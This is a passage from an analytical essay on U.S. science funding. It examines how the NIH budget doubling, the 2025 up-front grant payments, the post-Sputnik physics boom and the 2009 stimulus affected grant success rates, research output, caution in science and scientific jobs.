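### Was the problem built in?

In 2008, Michael Teitelbaum, a demographer who studies the scientific workforce, gave the name "structural disequilibrium" to the lasting gap between the research money that universities and scientists seek and the money available. When a field uses a budget increase to add trainees and laboratories, it also adds future grant applicants, which eventually raises the demand for further increases.

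Haggerty and Fenton report that in 2014 Bruce Alberts, Marc Kirschner, Shirley Tilghman and Harold Varmus traced the flaws of American biomedical research to an old assumption that its funding would grow almost indefinitely, which the doubling had reinforced. Varmus had been the NIH's director when the doubling began. Many scientists now call the result hypercompetition, meaning competition for grants and posts so intense that it takes time from research and discourages risk.

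If the problem is structural, restoring the budget should not restore the success rate. Budget increases from 2016 to 2023 tested this by bringing the NIH's purchasing power almost back to its 2003 peak. According to NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026), the agency made 7,592 R01-type awards in 2023, compared with 7,450 in 2003. But it received 42% more applications, so the success rate was 21.6%, down from 30.2%. The comparison is approximate because the NIH has changed which grants it counts as equivalent to an R01.

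This result fits Teitelbaum's diagnosis, but it can be explained without any unusual feedback. Growth of 42% in twenty years is less than 2% a year. Any field whose workforce grows even slowly while its budget buys no more than before will eventually find grants about as hard to win. The doubling sped this up by adding many applicants within a few years.

### What was already under way

Success rates had also fallen sharply before the budget doubled. Between 1987 and 1990 the overall rate for R01 applications dropped from 35.1% to 24.0%. In 1993 it was 23.0%, and the rate for newcomers was 15.6%, only slightly higher than the 2006 rates of 20.7% and 14.7%. The overall rate recovered to 30.9% by 1998, before the first big budget increase, helped by a 12% fall in applications since 1994. Experienced applicants still did worse than in 1980, when 43.8% of their applications succeeded.

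Success rates could therefore fall steeply without a doubling. The doubling better explains why the next fall came when it did and why it affected so many people. The number of R01 applicants rose from about 18,000 in 1993 to 23,000 in 2006, and many of the 2006 applicants worked at universities that had budgeted for continued growth. The NSF's similar decline suggests that even the fall after 2003 resulted partly from how the NIH divided its money.

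The average age at first grant was also rising before the doubling. Freeman and Van Reenen report that it was 35.2 in 1970, 37.3 in the mid-1980s and 42.9 in 2005. Scientists aged 35 and under won 22% of R01s in 1980 and 3% in 2005. After adjusting for the ageing of the scientific workforce, they find that a younger scientist's odds of winning an R01, relative to someone aged 45 or over, fell more than tenfold. They attribute this mostly to how biomedical laboratories work, with young scientists spending longer as postdocs in older scientists' groups. Gomez Diaz points to a steep rise in the age at first grant just after 1998, so the doubling may have contributed. But the rise did not continue through the following two decades of low success rates, and the average in 2025 was 42 (NIH, 2026).

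Most of the new grants went to established scientists who already had one, though the NIH could have used the boom to bring in more young scientists. Stephan reports that the share of investigators with more than one R01 grew from 22% to 29% during the doubling, while the number of first-time investigators grew by less than 10%. The share of R01 holders over 50 rose from less than a third in 1998 to almost 46% by 2010.

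### Paying in full up front

In 2025 success rates fell again, although the NIH's budget was almost level. The agency funded 13.0% of R01-type applications, down from 18.7% in 2024 and lower than in any year from 1980 to 2006. Applications rose by 12% and awards fell by 22%, so the fall in awards explains about two-thirds of the drop in the success rate.

A major cause was the agency's decision to pay for more grants in full at the start, which left less money for starting others.

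The drop in new grants is largely temporary, because a grant that the NIH has already paid in full takes no money from later budgets. In the earlier example, the agency normally starts 100 grants a year. If it switches to paying in full with half of its money for new grants, it can start only about 62 in the first year, but about 94 in the second and 109 in the third, as fewer old commitments come due. The NIH says the change makes future budgets more flexible, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Grants Policy Under the Second Trump Administration*. Berg sees some truth in this, but objects that the government could have protected research by adding money during the transition and instead proposed cutting the NIH's budget by about 40%. He suspects that the policy is a pretext for cutting research outside the agency.

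Delays in 2025 may be a simpler explanation for some of that year's up-front payments. Senior officials were holding up grants for an extra round of review, and the agency had lost many of the people who process awards. One institute went from eleven grants-management specialists to three, according to NPR's *These 6 charts show how NIH research funding has been reshaped* (2026). By summer the NIH was far behind in committing its money, and it had until the end of September to finish. *Multiyear Funding of NIH Research Grants* (2026), from the Association of American Medical Colleges, shows that up-front payments were rare until the last quarter of the budget year, when the agency used them to commit large sums quickly.

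By Berg's count, the share of money for new and renewed grants that the NIH paid up front rose from 16.2% in 2024 to 30.1% in 2025. The number of R01s paid this way rose from 21 to 743. The agency made 8,161 new and renewed project grants in 2025, about a fifth fewer than in 2024 but well above its earlier estimate of 6,095. The National Cancer Institute funded only about 400 grants instead of an expected 700, according to ACT for NIH (2025), an advocacy group.

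NIH (2026) also publishes the share of people, as distinct from applications, who won a new R01-type grant. These rates are higher because one person can submit several applications. Every group lost ground in 2025:

| Applicants for new R01-type grants | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-stage: no major NIH grant yet, within ten years of finishing training | 29.8% | 26.1% | 18.9% |
| Other newcomers | 18.0% | 15.8% | 10.0% |
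| At risk: would have no NIH funding next year without a new award | 27.0% | 23.9% | 16.9% |
| Established: funded next year in any case | 31.9% | 27.3% | 19.6% |

In 2025, 7,265 at-risk scientists failed to win one of these grants, compared with 5,620 in 2023. Some may have kept their funding by renewing an old grant or winning a smaller one. But applications from laboratories with few other options were rising as awards fell, much as they had after 2003.

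The number of awards recovered in 2026. The NIH made 15,680 new and renewed grants of all kinds, 2% fewer than in 2024, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026). Congress had capped up-front funding at its 2025 level, and the share of new and renewed project grants paid this way fell from 25% to 22%. The agency also gave R01-type grants to 1,648 early-stage scientists, up from 1,144 in 2025. It called this a record, but it was only slightly more than the 1,609 funded in 2022, when fewer people were applying.

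The 2026 success rate will not be known until the NIH releases its count of applications, usually well into the following budget year. It will probably still be low. Even if the NIH made 7,000 R01-type awards, as it did in 2024, and received 42,022 applications, as it did in 2025, the rate would be 16.7%, two percentage points below the 2024 rate.

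## Did the doubled budget produce more science, or safer science?

Most biomedical scientists believe the doubling sped up medical discovery, according to Freeman and Van Reenen, who found little clear evidence of this in the publication record. Critics also worry that scientists may have stopped proposing ideas that could fail once grants became hard to win.

### Counting papers

Frederick Sachs, a physiologist at the University at Buffalo, wanted evidence that scientists could use to lobby Congress for a larger NIH budget. For *Is the NIH budget saturated?* (2007), he searched a large index of journals for words such as "biology", "neuron" and "DNA" and counted the papers from American and foreign laboratories. American laboratories published more during the doubling, but so did foreign laboratories, whose budgets had not doubled. The American count did not fall after the doubling ended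 in 2003. Sachs concluded that the NIH was funding some great science but spending its money inefficiently.

His own figures show a slight acceleration. The number of American papers on neurons grew by 2.9% a year from 1996 to 1999 and 3.6% from 1999 to 2005. By 2005 the faster rate would have added about 4% to the yearly number of papers, while the NIH's real budget had risen by 66% between 1998 and 2003. Even that 4% may not be extra science, because the index grew from 4,500 to 6,500 journals between 1994 and 2006.

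Elizabeth McNally used similar counts to reach the opposite conclusion. In her *2012 American Society for Clinical Investigation Presidential Address*, which urged scientists to lobby for research, she plotted yearly search results for "cancer" and "cardiovascular" in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. In the caption, she credits the doubling with "effectively doubling scientific output". But PubMed covers journals from around the world, so its totals rise with research in any country, and Sachs's comparison with foreign laboratories is the better test.

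The number of papers published is a weak measure of the doubling's effect, because nobody knows how many papers American laboratories would have published without it. Other countries were expanding their research quickly, and Freeman and Van Reenen report that the American share of the world's science articles fell from 39% in 1988 to 29% in 2005. Without the extra money, the number of American papers might have grown more slowly than before. Jacob and Lefgren (2007) also point out, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, that the number of journals limits the total number of papers, so counting all papers is a poor way to measure scientific progress.

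Timing is another difficulty. An NIH institute director suggested to Sachs that the results might take years to appear. Sachs replied that the delay would have to be longer than ten years, whereas NIH grants last only three to five. But the first big increase came in the 1999 budget, and a five-year grant awarded in 2003 was still running when he wrote.

A comparison between fields within the United States avoids some of these problems. From 1995 to 2005, biology and medicine received a growing share of the country's basic research budget, but their share of American science and engineering articles did not grow. Freeman and Van Reenen consider this, along with Sachs's counts, consistent with the idea that a slower increase would have produced more science. The data are also consistent with funding having little effect on the number of papers, however quickly it grows. *Be Careful What You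 Wish For*, an article in *Issues in Science and Technology*, notes that the number of American biomedical papers had been growing steadily before 1999 too.

If the doubling did fail to raise output, one possible reason is that new money can push up salaries before it adds many researchers. Freeman and Van Reenen mention this possibility, but the recruitment of foreign postdocs probably weakened the effect on salaries.

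### Applicants on either side of the funding line

Scientists who win grants would probably publish more than other applicants even without the money, because reviewers favour people with better ideas and stronger records. Jacob and Lefgren tried to separate the effect of the money from these existing differences, using 54,742 R01 applications that 18,135 scientists sent to the NIH between 1980 and 2000.

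The NIH generally funded proposals in order of their review scores. The cutoff score varied between institutes and years, and applicants could not know it in advance. Scientists who just made the cutoff should therefore closely resemble those who just missed it, apart from the grant. If the funded scientists later publish more, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

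The NIH did not follow the funding line strictly, and many scientists who missed it revised their proposals and applied again. The agency eventually funded 24% of the applications that first missed the line, so Jacob and Lefgren couldn't treat all of those applicants as unfunded. They measured how sharply the chance of eventually winning a grant changed around the line, and checked whether the number of papers changed with it.

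The average R01 in Jacob and Lefgren's sample was worth $1.7 million. Winning one led to about one more paper over the next five years, an increase of about 7% on the 14 papers that unsuccessful applicants typically published. The estimate based on the funding line was 0.85 of a paper, with a margin of error from about one paper fewer to nearly three more. A more conventional comparison, which adjusted for scores and earlier publications, gave 1.18. The first figure may be too low, because scientists who narrowly won had published less beforehand, and the second may be too high if reviewers spotted talent that the records did not show. The true effect is probably small and close to these two estimates, and the version published in 2011 reports the same effect.

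R01 grants helped scientists under 45 more than older ones, and an NIH postdoctoral fellowship raised publications by about 20% over five years. A fellowship often pays for all of a young scientist's research time, whereas an established professor usually has other support.

That difference may explain why the R01 effect was so small. Either the extra money did little for scientists near the funding cutoff, or rejected applicants found money elsewhere. To check, Jacob and Lefgren read the acknowledgements in a sample of papers by funded and rejected applicants. The average paper listed 2.45 sources of funding. Rejected applicants were less likely to list the NIH but just as likely to list at least one source, which might be a foundation or a co-author's grant. This supports the idea that they found money elsewhere, although projects that ended because the NIH rejected them would not appear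 in the acknowledgements.

Heyard and Hottenrott (2020), in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, matched winners of Swiss National Science Foundation grants with rejected applicants who had similar records and review scores. The winners published about one more paper in each of the next three years, a much larger effect than in the American study. This may be because the foundation provides by far the largest share of outside research money at Swiss universities, so rejected scientists there have fewer other sources of funding. But the winners may also have been more able in ways that the scores and records didn't capture, which would inflate the result.

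Most of the American applications predate the doubling, and all predate the years of flat funding. A scientist who was denied a grant in 1995 could often rely on a colleague's. After 2003 more colleagues were losing their own grants, so a rejection may have done more damage than Jacob and Lefgren measured.

### From grants to patents

Papers are a poor measure of whether research helps patients. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues looked instead at patents held by drug and biotechnology companies in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2015). Companies turn much of what scientists learn into treatments, and in 2008 they paid for 59% of American medical research, compared with 28% for the NIH.

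Comparing well-funded research areas with poorly funded ones could mislead, because the NIH may put more money into areas that are already promising, where companies would have patented more anyway. Azoulay and colleagues avoided this problem by using a quirk in how the NIH chooses grants. Each study section judges one branch of science, such as cell signalling, and ranks proposals about many diseases. Each institute covers one group of diseases and funds the proposals assigned to it in order of those ranks.

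A study section on cell signalling might give the same rank to a cancer proposal and a diabetes proposal. If the cancer institute received many better-ranked proposals from other study sections that year, it rejects the cancer proposal. If the diabetes institute had weaker competition, it funds the diabetes proposal. Research on cell signalling in diabetes then gets more money for reasons unrelated to the quality of the proposals. Azoulay and colleagues call this extra money a windfall. They compared areas that had similar proposals but different windfalls, and adjusted for changes over time in each disease and each branch of science.

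They then traced the money forward, from grants to the papers they supported to the patents that cite those papers. This method can link a grant to a patent in a distant field many years later. They also counted company patents on related subjects that did not cite NIH-funded work, because public money might simply replace research that companies would have paid for themselves, in which case the total number of patents would not rise.

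Total output did rise. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.3 more company patents, or about one for every two or three grants. The estimate has changed between drafts; *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives 3.1 patents. Half of the patents concerned a different disease than the one the grant targeted, so studies that look for results only within one disease miss much of the benefit. Related work by three of the same economists found that basic and applied grants were about equally likely to contribute to patents, according to *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017).

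The NIH's yearly budget was $13.5 billion larger in 2003 than in 1998. If every extra $10 million had produced 2.3 patents, the extra money in 2003 alone would have led to about 3,100. The real figure was probably lower. The 2.3 estimate comes from modest differences in funding between research areas from 1980 onwards, when laboratories could usually absorb the extra money without much disruption. It may not hold when nearly every area grows quickly at once.

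### Why the two kinds of study disagree

*The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity*, a study of academic chemistry, notes that researchers have measured the effect of funding at different levels, from the individual scientist upwards. The estimates differ greatly by level. Heyard and Hottenrott cite work on whole universities that used the politics of congressional spending to identify funding increases unrelated to a university's quality, and found that an extra $1 million produced 10 to 16 more papers. At that rate, a $1.7 million grant would produce 17 to 27 more papers, but Jacob and Lefgren found about one.

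Both results can be right. Suppose a field's funders can pay for 60 projects, and the NIH rejects one of two equally good proposals. A foundation then funds the rejected proposal instead of a weaker one. The two scientists publish about the same amount, so comparing them suggests that the NIH grant made no difference. But if the NIH gets enough money for ten more projects, the field's total rises from 60 to 70.

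Comparisons between individuals also miss how one scientist's grant helps another. A rejected scientist may use a winner's discovery or work in the winner's laboratory, which narrows the gap between them while raising the field's total output. Jacob and Lefgren acknowledge both problems and warn that their result does not mean NIH funding has little value.

Studies of whole areas can err in the other direction. If companies move their research from elsewhere into a well-funded area, that area's gain in patents will exceed the country's. But these studies come closer to the question Congress faced in 1998, which was how much money to give the NIH in total. On that question, the patent study is the strongest evidence that extra money produced more useful research, though it does not show that the doubling was an efficient way to spend it.

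### More money for the same scientists

The return on new money also depends on who receives it. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, compared the grants of 12,720 researchers in Québec between 1998 and 2012 with the papers they published. Among health researchers, those with 10% more funding published about 2.4% more papers. By that estimate, a scientist whose funding doubled would publish about 19% more papers, or about 32% more if unusual cases, such as heavily funded people who published little, are excluded.

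An earlier study of 720 American bioscientists, which Mongeon and colleagues cite, found a better return. Laboratories with 10% larger budgets published 7.5% more papers. In both studies, output grew more slowly than funding. Neither was an experiment, and researchers with large grants may differ from others in what they study and how much it costs. Large projects can also produce fewer but more important papers, although the most heavily funded researchers in Québec did not stand out for the influence of their work.

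During the doubling, a growing share of NIH investigators held more than one R01, and the average grant grew. If each additional dollar given to a laboratory produces less research than the last, these changes would have limited the number of papers even if every scientist used the money well. More grants for new investigators might have produced more research, if universities could find them positions and space.

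### How scarce grants could discourage risk

When money is short, small doubts can keep a proposal from getting a grant. On the NIH's old scale, 1 was the best score and 5 the worst, and the agency averaged the reviewers' scores. Suppose three reviewers each give a conventional proposal 1.5. Two of them love a bolder proposal and give it 1.0, but the third expects it to fail and gives it 3.4, for an average of 1.8. If the NIH can fund every proposal scoring 2.0 or better, both get grants. If the cutoff is 1.6, the third reviewer's score keeps the bolder one from being funded.

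Applicants can anticipate this. Suppose reviewers' doubts lower a bold proposal's chance of funding by five percentage points. When an ordinary proposal has a 30% chance, the bold one has 25%, so it is the better choice if success would be worth at least 1.2 times as much as with the ordinary one. When the ordinary proposal's chance falls to 15%, the bold one has 10% and success must be worth at least 1.5 times as much, so some ideas that were worth proposing before no longer are.

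This result depends on the penalty staying at five points. If doubt instead always cut a proposal's chances by a sixth, scarcity would change nothing. Scarcity could even favor bold proposals. When reviewers disagree widely about unusual ideas, a few will get outstanding average scores by luck, and only outstanding scores win when money is short. Whether scarcity makes science more cautious therefore depends on how reviewers and applicants behave.

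Competition also takes up time that scientists could spend on difficult research. Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds*, cite studies from several disciplines that found writing a proposal takes about 25 to 50 days. At the NIH's success rates for R01s, that comes to 83 to 166 days of writing per award in 2003 and 121 to 242 in 2006. These figures rely on researchers' memories, and other evidence suggests a lighter burden. In one survey, American academics spent an average of 4.6 hours a week writing grant proposals, far less than the 60% of working time that Robert Siliciano described to the Senate.

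### Did NIH-funded science become more cautious?

Stephen Strittmatter, a neurologist at Yale, testified to the same panel as Siliciano in March 2007. He said his laboratory had discovered the Nogo receptor, a molecule involved in nerve regeneration, during the doubling, when researchers were more willing to take risks. Since then, he said, they had "become worriers, not explorers", according to Agres in *'Looming crisis' from NIH budget*. His testimony compares the right two periods, the doubling and the years after it, which most research on caution does not do. But it is one scientist's impression, given at a hearing where researchers were asking for more money.

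Mikko Packalen and Jay Bhattacharya took a broader measure in *NIH funding and the pursuit of edge science* (2020). They dated the ideas in published biomedical papers by when those ideas first appeared in the literature, then checked which papers had NIH support. The NIH supported work on fairly new ideas more often than work on old ones, but papers that used the very newest ideas were less likely to have its support than papers whose ideas had been around for at least seven years. The agency's tendency to fund work on the latest advances had also declined over several decades.

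That decline is the best evidence that NIH funding became more conservative, but it was a long trend and doesn't isolate the effect of the doubling. Success rates had also fallen steeply between 1987 and 1993, and laboratories were growing larger and their leaders older throughout the period. Any of these changes could have made research more cautious. To attribute the decline to the doubling, a study would have to show that support for new ideas held up while success rates were steady, then fell unusually fast after 2003.

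In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso tested whether the terms of a grant affect how much risk scientists take. They studied investigators at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private organisation that funds biomedical scientists for years at a time without tying them to a particular project. The institute tolerates early failure, whereas an NIH grant pays for a specified project and can be denied renewal if the results disappoint. Compared with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants, the Hughes investigators published many more highly cited papers and explored more new subjects. They also published more papers that attracted little attention, as one would expect if they were taking bigger risks.

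The study makes it plausible that secure funding encourages bold work. But it compares two ways of supporting scientists and does not measure a change in the NIH budget, so it too leaves the effect of the doubling open. The Hughes institute also chose its investigators for their promise and gave them generous support and prestige. The comparison group accounts for much of the difference in talent, but the effect of long-term security is harder to separate from the effect of more money.

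### How reviewers treat risky ideas

Research on reviewers offers some support for the worry. Schweiger and colleagues describe a study of the European Research Council, a large public funder, which found a bias against applicants who had done high-risk research. Most of the bias arose at the first stage, when panel members had only a short description of the project and the applicant's record. The study covers a different funder and doesn't show whether the bias grew as money became scarce, but the NIH faces a similar problem when its reviewers have to sort many proposals quickly.

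Competition does not always favour conventional work, however. A Japanese study compared papers from competitive grants with papers from the regular money that universities receive without applying. It measured a paper's novelty by whether it cited combinations of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Papers from competitive grants were more novel on average, but this held only for senior and male researchers. Among junior women, papers from competitive grants were less novel. Reviewers may be more willing to trust an unusual idea from someone with a long record.

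*Big Names or Big Ideas* (Danielle Li and Leila Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better review scores led to more papers, citations and patents, even after adjustment for the applicants' earlier records and institutions. This supports the case for peer review, because reviewers seem to recognise something useful in a proposal beyond the applicant's reputation.

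But Schweiger and colleagues cite several studies that found no relationship between reviewers' rankings and later publications or citations, and others that found only a weak one. A review of this work suggests that panels can tell good proposals from flawed ones but struggle to rank the best. This fits Bourne's view that proposals near the top are often equally good, and it implies that funding decisions get worse as success rates fall.

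A review panel could predict citations well by always backing solid, incremental projects and still miss the rare idea that changes a field. Li and Agha found that grants with better scores also had more very highly cited papers, which partly answers this objection. But their data cover only grants that the NIH funded, not the bold proposals it rejected.

In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) study how much science loses because money goes to the wrong researchers. They used a survey in which professors at about 150 American institutions chose between hypothetical jobs with different salaries, research funding and administrative duties. A professor who would give up a lot of salary for more research funding probably expects to use the funding well. The median professor would give up 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar of research funding.

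From these choices, Bertolotti and colleagues estimated how productive each researcher expected to be and the best division of money and time among them. More productive researchers already had more of both, so the system was working to some extent. But the best division would raise scientific output as much as a 40% increase in funding would under the current one. The estimate covers all the sciences and relies on hypothetical choices, and the team treats the gains as an upper bound. It also measures the output researchers expect, so it cannot show whether the money would go to bolder ideas.

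## Did surges in other fields end the same way?

American physics went through a longer boom and a harder bust a generation before the NIH doubling. Funding for energy research rose and fell after the 1973 oil shock, and biomedical laboratories had a second, shorter surge when the 2009 stimulus law gave the NIH about $10 billion. Comparing these cases helps separate the usual effects of a funding surge from those specific to the NIH.

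### Physics after Sputnik

Before the Second World War, the number of physics PhDs that American universities awarded each year doubled about every thirteen years. Between 1945 and 1951 it doubled every 1.7 years, according to the historian David Kaiser's *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas* (2012). Some of that growth was recovery from a wartime plunge in enrolment. The number levelled off in the 1950s, then rose quickly again after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. American universities awarded about 500 physics PhDs in 1955, 1,000 in 1965 and more than 1,500 in 1970, according to a Physics Today history of its own job advertisements (2018). The number of universities awarding them grew from 78 in 1960 to 148 in 1970.

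In a lecture at MIT, Kaiser (2020) cites the historian Paul Forman's finding that American funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the Second World War. Military agencies and the commission that ran the nuclear weapons programme supplied 96% of that funding in 1949 and 98% in 1954. After Sputnik, Congress passed the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which spent about $1 billion on education in subjects Congress considered useful for defence. The act paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when American universities were producing about 2,500 PhDs a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences combined.

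Supporters of the act relied on a misleading statistic. In 1955 Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, published tables that seemed to show the Soviet Union graduating two to three times as many scientists and engineers as the United States. He warned at length that the degrees were not comparable, partly because many Soviet students took their courses by post. The ratio also covered only engineering, agriculture and health combined, not science or mathematics. In physics, his tables gave the United States a two-to-one lead. Officials, journalists and leading physicists repeated the ratio without the warnings. Kaiser compares the result to a speculative bubble, in which excitement attracts investment and the investment creates more excitement.

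Comparison with other countries gives a rough check on how much American policy mattered. In Britain, physics PhDs grew no faster than PhDs overall in the decade after Sputnik, and in Canada they grew more slowly. Population growth doesn't explain the American boom, because the share of Americans in their late twenties, the usual age for a PhD, was falling at the time.

### The physics jobs crisis

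Physics suffered several setbacks at once in the late 1960s. Defense Department auditors questioned whether funding basic research at universities had been worthwhile, and students protesting against the Vietnam War objected to the Pentagon's presence on campus. The government ended draft deferments for graduate students in 1969. Better relations with the Soviet Union and a weak economy then led to large cuts in federal spending on defence and education.

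The American Institute of Physics ran a placement service that matched physicists with employers. Physics Today gives its figures:

| Year | Jobs listed | Applicants | Applicants per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 514 | 449 | 0.9 |
| 1968 | 253 | 989 | 3.9 |
| 1971 | 53 | 1,053 | 19.9 |

These ratios exaggerate how hard it was to find work. They cover only jobs that employers chose to list and people who chose to register, and an employer with plenty of candidates has little reason to list a job. In 1969, 30% of job-seekers with new physics PhDs had received no offers, so most had at least one. But the fall in listings is too steep to be an artefact of the method. Koch described an "abruptly dismal job market" in *On physics and employment of physicists in 1970* (June 1971) and asked why it had come so suddenly.

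The yearly number of new physics PhDs kept rising until 1971, three years after applicants had come to outnumber jobs by nearly four to one, partly because training took so long. A physics PhD took about five years, so a typical 1971 graduate had enrolled around 1966, just after a long period in which employers at the placement service had outnumbered applicants.

Signs of weaker demand from employers had appeared earlier. In January 1958, job advertisements made up 44% of the non-classified advertising in Physics Today. By 1965 their share had fallen to 25%, while universities were still expanding their PhD programmes. In January 1975, only one of the magazine's 116 larger advertisements offered a job.

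Physicists also had fewer job options than the biomedical scientists of the 2000s. During the boom, a new PhD could choose between universities, weapons laboratories and aircraft companies, but many of these employers depended on the same federal defence budget and cut back at the same time. Companies outside defence weren't always keen to hire physicists either. *Supply and demand for physicists* (Strassenburg, 1970) reported that industrial employers thought new PhDs were too specialised and looked down on applied research.

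New graduates therefore suffered most, and their profession was slow to accept any responsibility. In June 1969 the editor of Physics Today, R. Hobart Ellis Jr, wrote that finding a job was the physicist's own responsibility. William Greenberg, a graduate student in San Diego, replied that it would be "inherently dishonest" to encourage students to study physics and then disown them when they couldn't find work.

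Physics then shrank. By 1980 the yearly number of new PhDs had fallen 47% from its peak, compared with 8% across all fields. The decline began with admissions, and by 1974 first-year graduate enrolment was more than 60% below its 1960s peak. In biomedicine, by contrast, the number of people applying for NIH grants kept rising for at least a decade after 2003.

A general contraction of American universities caused some of the damage. History had grown along with the universities but had no Sputnik campaign of its own. Even so, the number of history PhDs fell by 39%, and there were 2,481 applicants for 188 jobs at one meeting around 1970.

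### What crowding did to physics

Kaiser's *Quantum Legacies* (2020) traces how the boom changed the teaching of quantum mechanics, the theory of matter at the scale of atoms. At Berkeley in the 1930s, Robert Oppenheimer lectured to about two dozen people at a time and spent many hours on what the theory meant, such as why it predicts only probabilities. By the mid-1950s, most first-year graduate courses in the subject had 40 to 60 students, and those at Berkeley and MIT had more than 100.

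Because some departments grew later than others, Kaiser could use surviving lecture notes to compare large and small classes from the same years. Lecturers with classes three times as large spent about a fifth as much of the course on conceptual questions. Lothar Nordheim, who had a dozen students at Duke in 1950, gave two lectures to a single experiment that shows particles behaving like waves. Freeman Dyson had nearly three times as many students at Cornell and told them he would not follow the textbook closely because it had "too much philosophy".

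Lecturers' tastes also differed, so the comparison alone doesn't prove that class size was the cause. The reversal after the bust is better evidence. Stanford's physics department admitted 37 graduate students in 1969 and 18 in 1970. In 1972 it rewrote its main exam so that 40% of the problems included short-answer or essay questions, nearly double the earlier share, and started an informal seminar on speculative ideas. Textbooks changed as well. Only about 10% of the 6,261 problems in American graduate textbooks from 1949 to 1979 asked students to discuss anything in words, but more than half did in one book published in 1976.

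Students in the crowded courses of the 1950s and 1960s learned to solve problems that would have stumped leading physicists ten or twenty years earlier, so Kaiser does not think the courses were easier. But students spent less time on what the equations meant, and few people noticed the loss at the time.

Student numbers could also determine which research a department wanted. In the early 1950s Berkeley dismissed a young theorist after a year and a half, although the head of department thought his research and teaching were more than adequate. He worked on difficult questions in quantum field theory that didn't break up into thesis topics, and Berkeley had more than 200 graduate students who needed them. This is one case from the country's largest physics department, but it shows how a training boom can push a field towards safe research without any shortage of grants. People in the NIH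 debate usually blame caution on competition for money after a boom, but the pressure at Berkeley came during one.

The boom also hastened specialisation. The Physical Review, the leading American physics journal, published fewer than 5,000 pages in 1951 and more than 30,000 in 1974. In a 1955 vote, most of the American Physical Society members who replied favoured splitting it, but the society's council refused because influential members feared that physics would break into separate compartments. The journal split into four in 1970, the year submissions stopped growing, and it remained divided after enrolment fell, although teaching partly recovered. Kaiser accepts that fields tend to specialise as they grow but argues that the boom made physics specialise too fast for physicists to manage.

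Universities short of money and physicists short of jobs also turned to temporary postdoctoral posts as a stopgap, and the practice continued after the crisis. By 2004, 67% of new physics PhDs said they would take a postdoc, according to Physics Today. The biomedical surplus of postdocs thus had a counterpart in physics, which the NIH doubling barely touched.

Physics went through a second boom and bust. In the 1980s, President Reagan's military build-up and fear of Japanese competition pushed the number of physics PhDs back up almost to its earlier peak. The National Science Foundation added to the enthusiasm by projecting a shortage of 675,000 scientists and engineers by 2010, in a study that estimated supply and ignored demand. The Cold War ended, and by 2002 the yearly number of physics PhDs was 26% below its 1990s peak. A later National Research Council panel concluded that nobody had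 accurately forecast the supply of and demand for scientists, despite attempts since the 1950s, which suggests that funders can't rely on forecasts to avoid a surplus.

### The 2009 stimulus

President Obama signed the stimulus law on 17 February 2009, during the recession, to save and create jobs. It gave the NIH $10.4 billion to commit over two budget years. Spread evenly, that raised the agency's yearly budget by about a sixth. Unlike the doubling, this surge had an end date written into the law.

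The NIH advertised at least $200 million for 200 or more awards under a new programme, the Challenge Grants. Scientists sent in about 21,000 applications, more than double what the NIH's review office usually handled in a round, according to the NIH Center for Scientific Review's *Challenge Grant Applications Challenge CSR* (2009). The office had to review them in half the usual time because the awards were due before the end of September. NIH (2009) said more than 18,000 scientists would take part in the reviews.

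The agency made 892 awards, more than four times as many as it had first planned, worth $429 million in total, but only about 4% of applicants succeeded. If each proposal took 25 to 50 days to write, as earlier studies of grant writing suggest, applicants spent roughly 590 to 1,180 days per award, about seven times as much as for an R01 in 2003. That is probably an overestimate, since applicants had less than three months between the signing of the law and the count of applications. Still, the number of applications shows how much unmet demand had built up six years after the doubling ended, and a warning that the money was temporary did little to deter applicants.

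Challenge Grants used less than 5% of the stimulus money that the NIH spent on grants. The NIH put much more into two routes that needed no new competition: $1.73 billion for 4,497 proposals that reviewers had already judged but had missed the funding cutoff, and $1.93 billion for supplements to existing grants. Together they took about 41% of the grant money and created far less work for applicants and reviewers. The NIH still wanted some new research, which supplements may not produce, but the contrast suggests that an agency can spend a windfall with little extra work if it keeps a list of good proposals it could not fund.

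The effect on staff after the money ended is harder to establish. The NIH estimated that the stimulus created or kept about 50,000 jobs, including about 5,000 summer places for students and science teachers. It noted that the number would fluctuate as projects started and finished, but its estimate doesn't cover what happened to people afterwards. The other 45,000 or so jobs equal about 15% of the number of people NIH grants support today, so the end of the money could have put a noticeable share of the workforce at risk.

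Later budgets made it difficult for laboratories to keep all the staff they had hired with stimulus money. The NIH's regular budget was almost the same in 2013 as in 2007, but it bought about 15% less research. To keep these staff, laboratories had to compete with every other laboratory for money from that budget. Some of the staff probably moved to other grants and others probably left, but how many did each is unknown. The drop was also less sudden than a two-year programme implies, because the awards began and ended at different times.

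The stimulus could not have created a wave of new PhDs by itself, because it ended before a student who enrolled in 2009 could graduate. The NIH spent $845 million of the stimulus money on 93 projects to improve research facilities, and another $130 million on expensive instruments. New equipment remains useful when a budget falls, but any extra laboratory space needed grants to fill it, as buildings from the doubling years had.

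### Energy research after the oil shock

In October 1973 Arab oil producers stopped selling to the United States, and the price of oil rose about fourfold within months. By the end of the decade, federal spending on energy research had grown several times over in real terms. Congress created the Department of Energy in 1977 to bring together work on nuclear power, coal, solar energy and conservation. After the Iranian revolution raised oil prices again, Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980 to support commercial plants to make liquid fuel from coal and oil shale.

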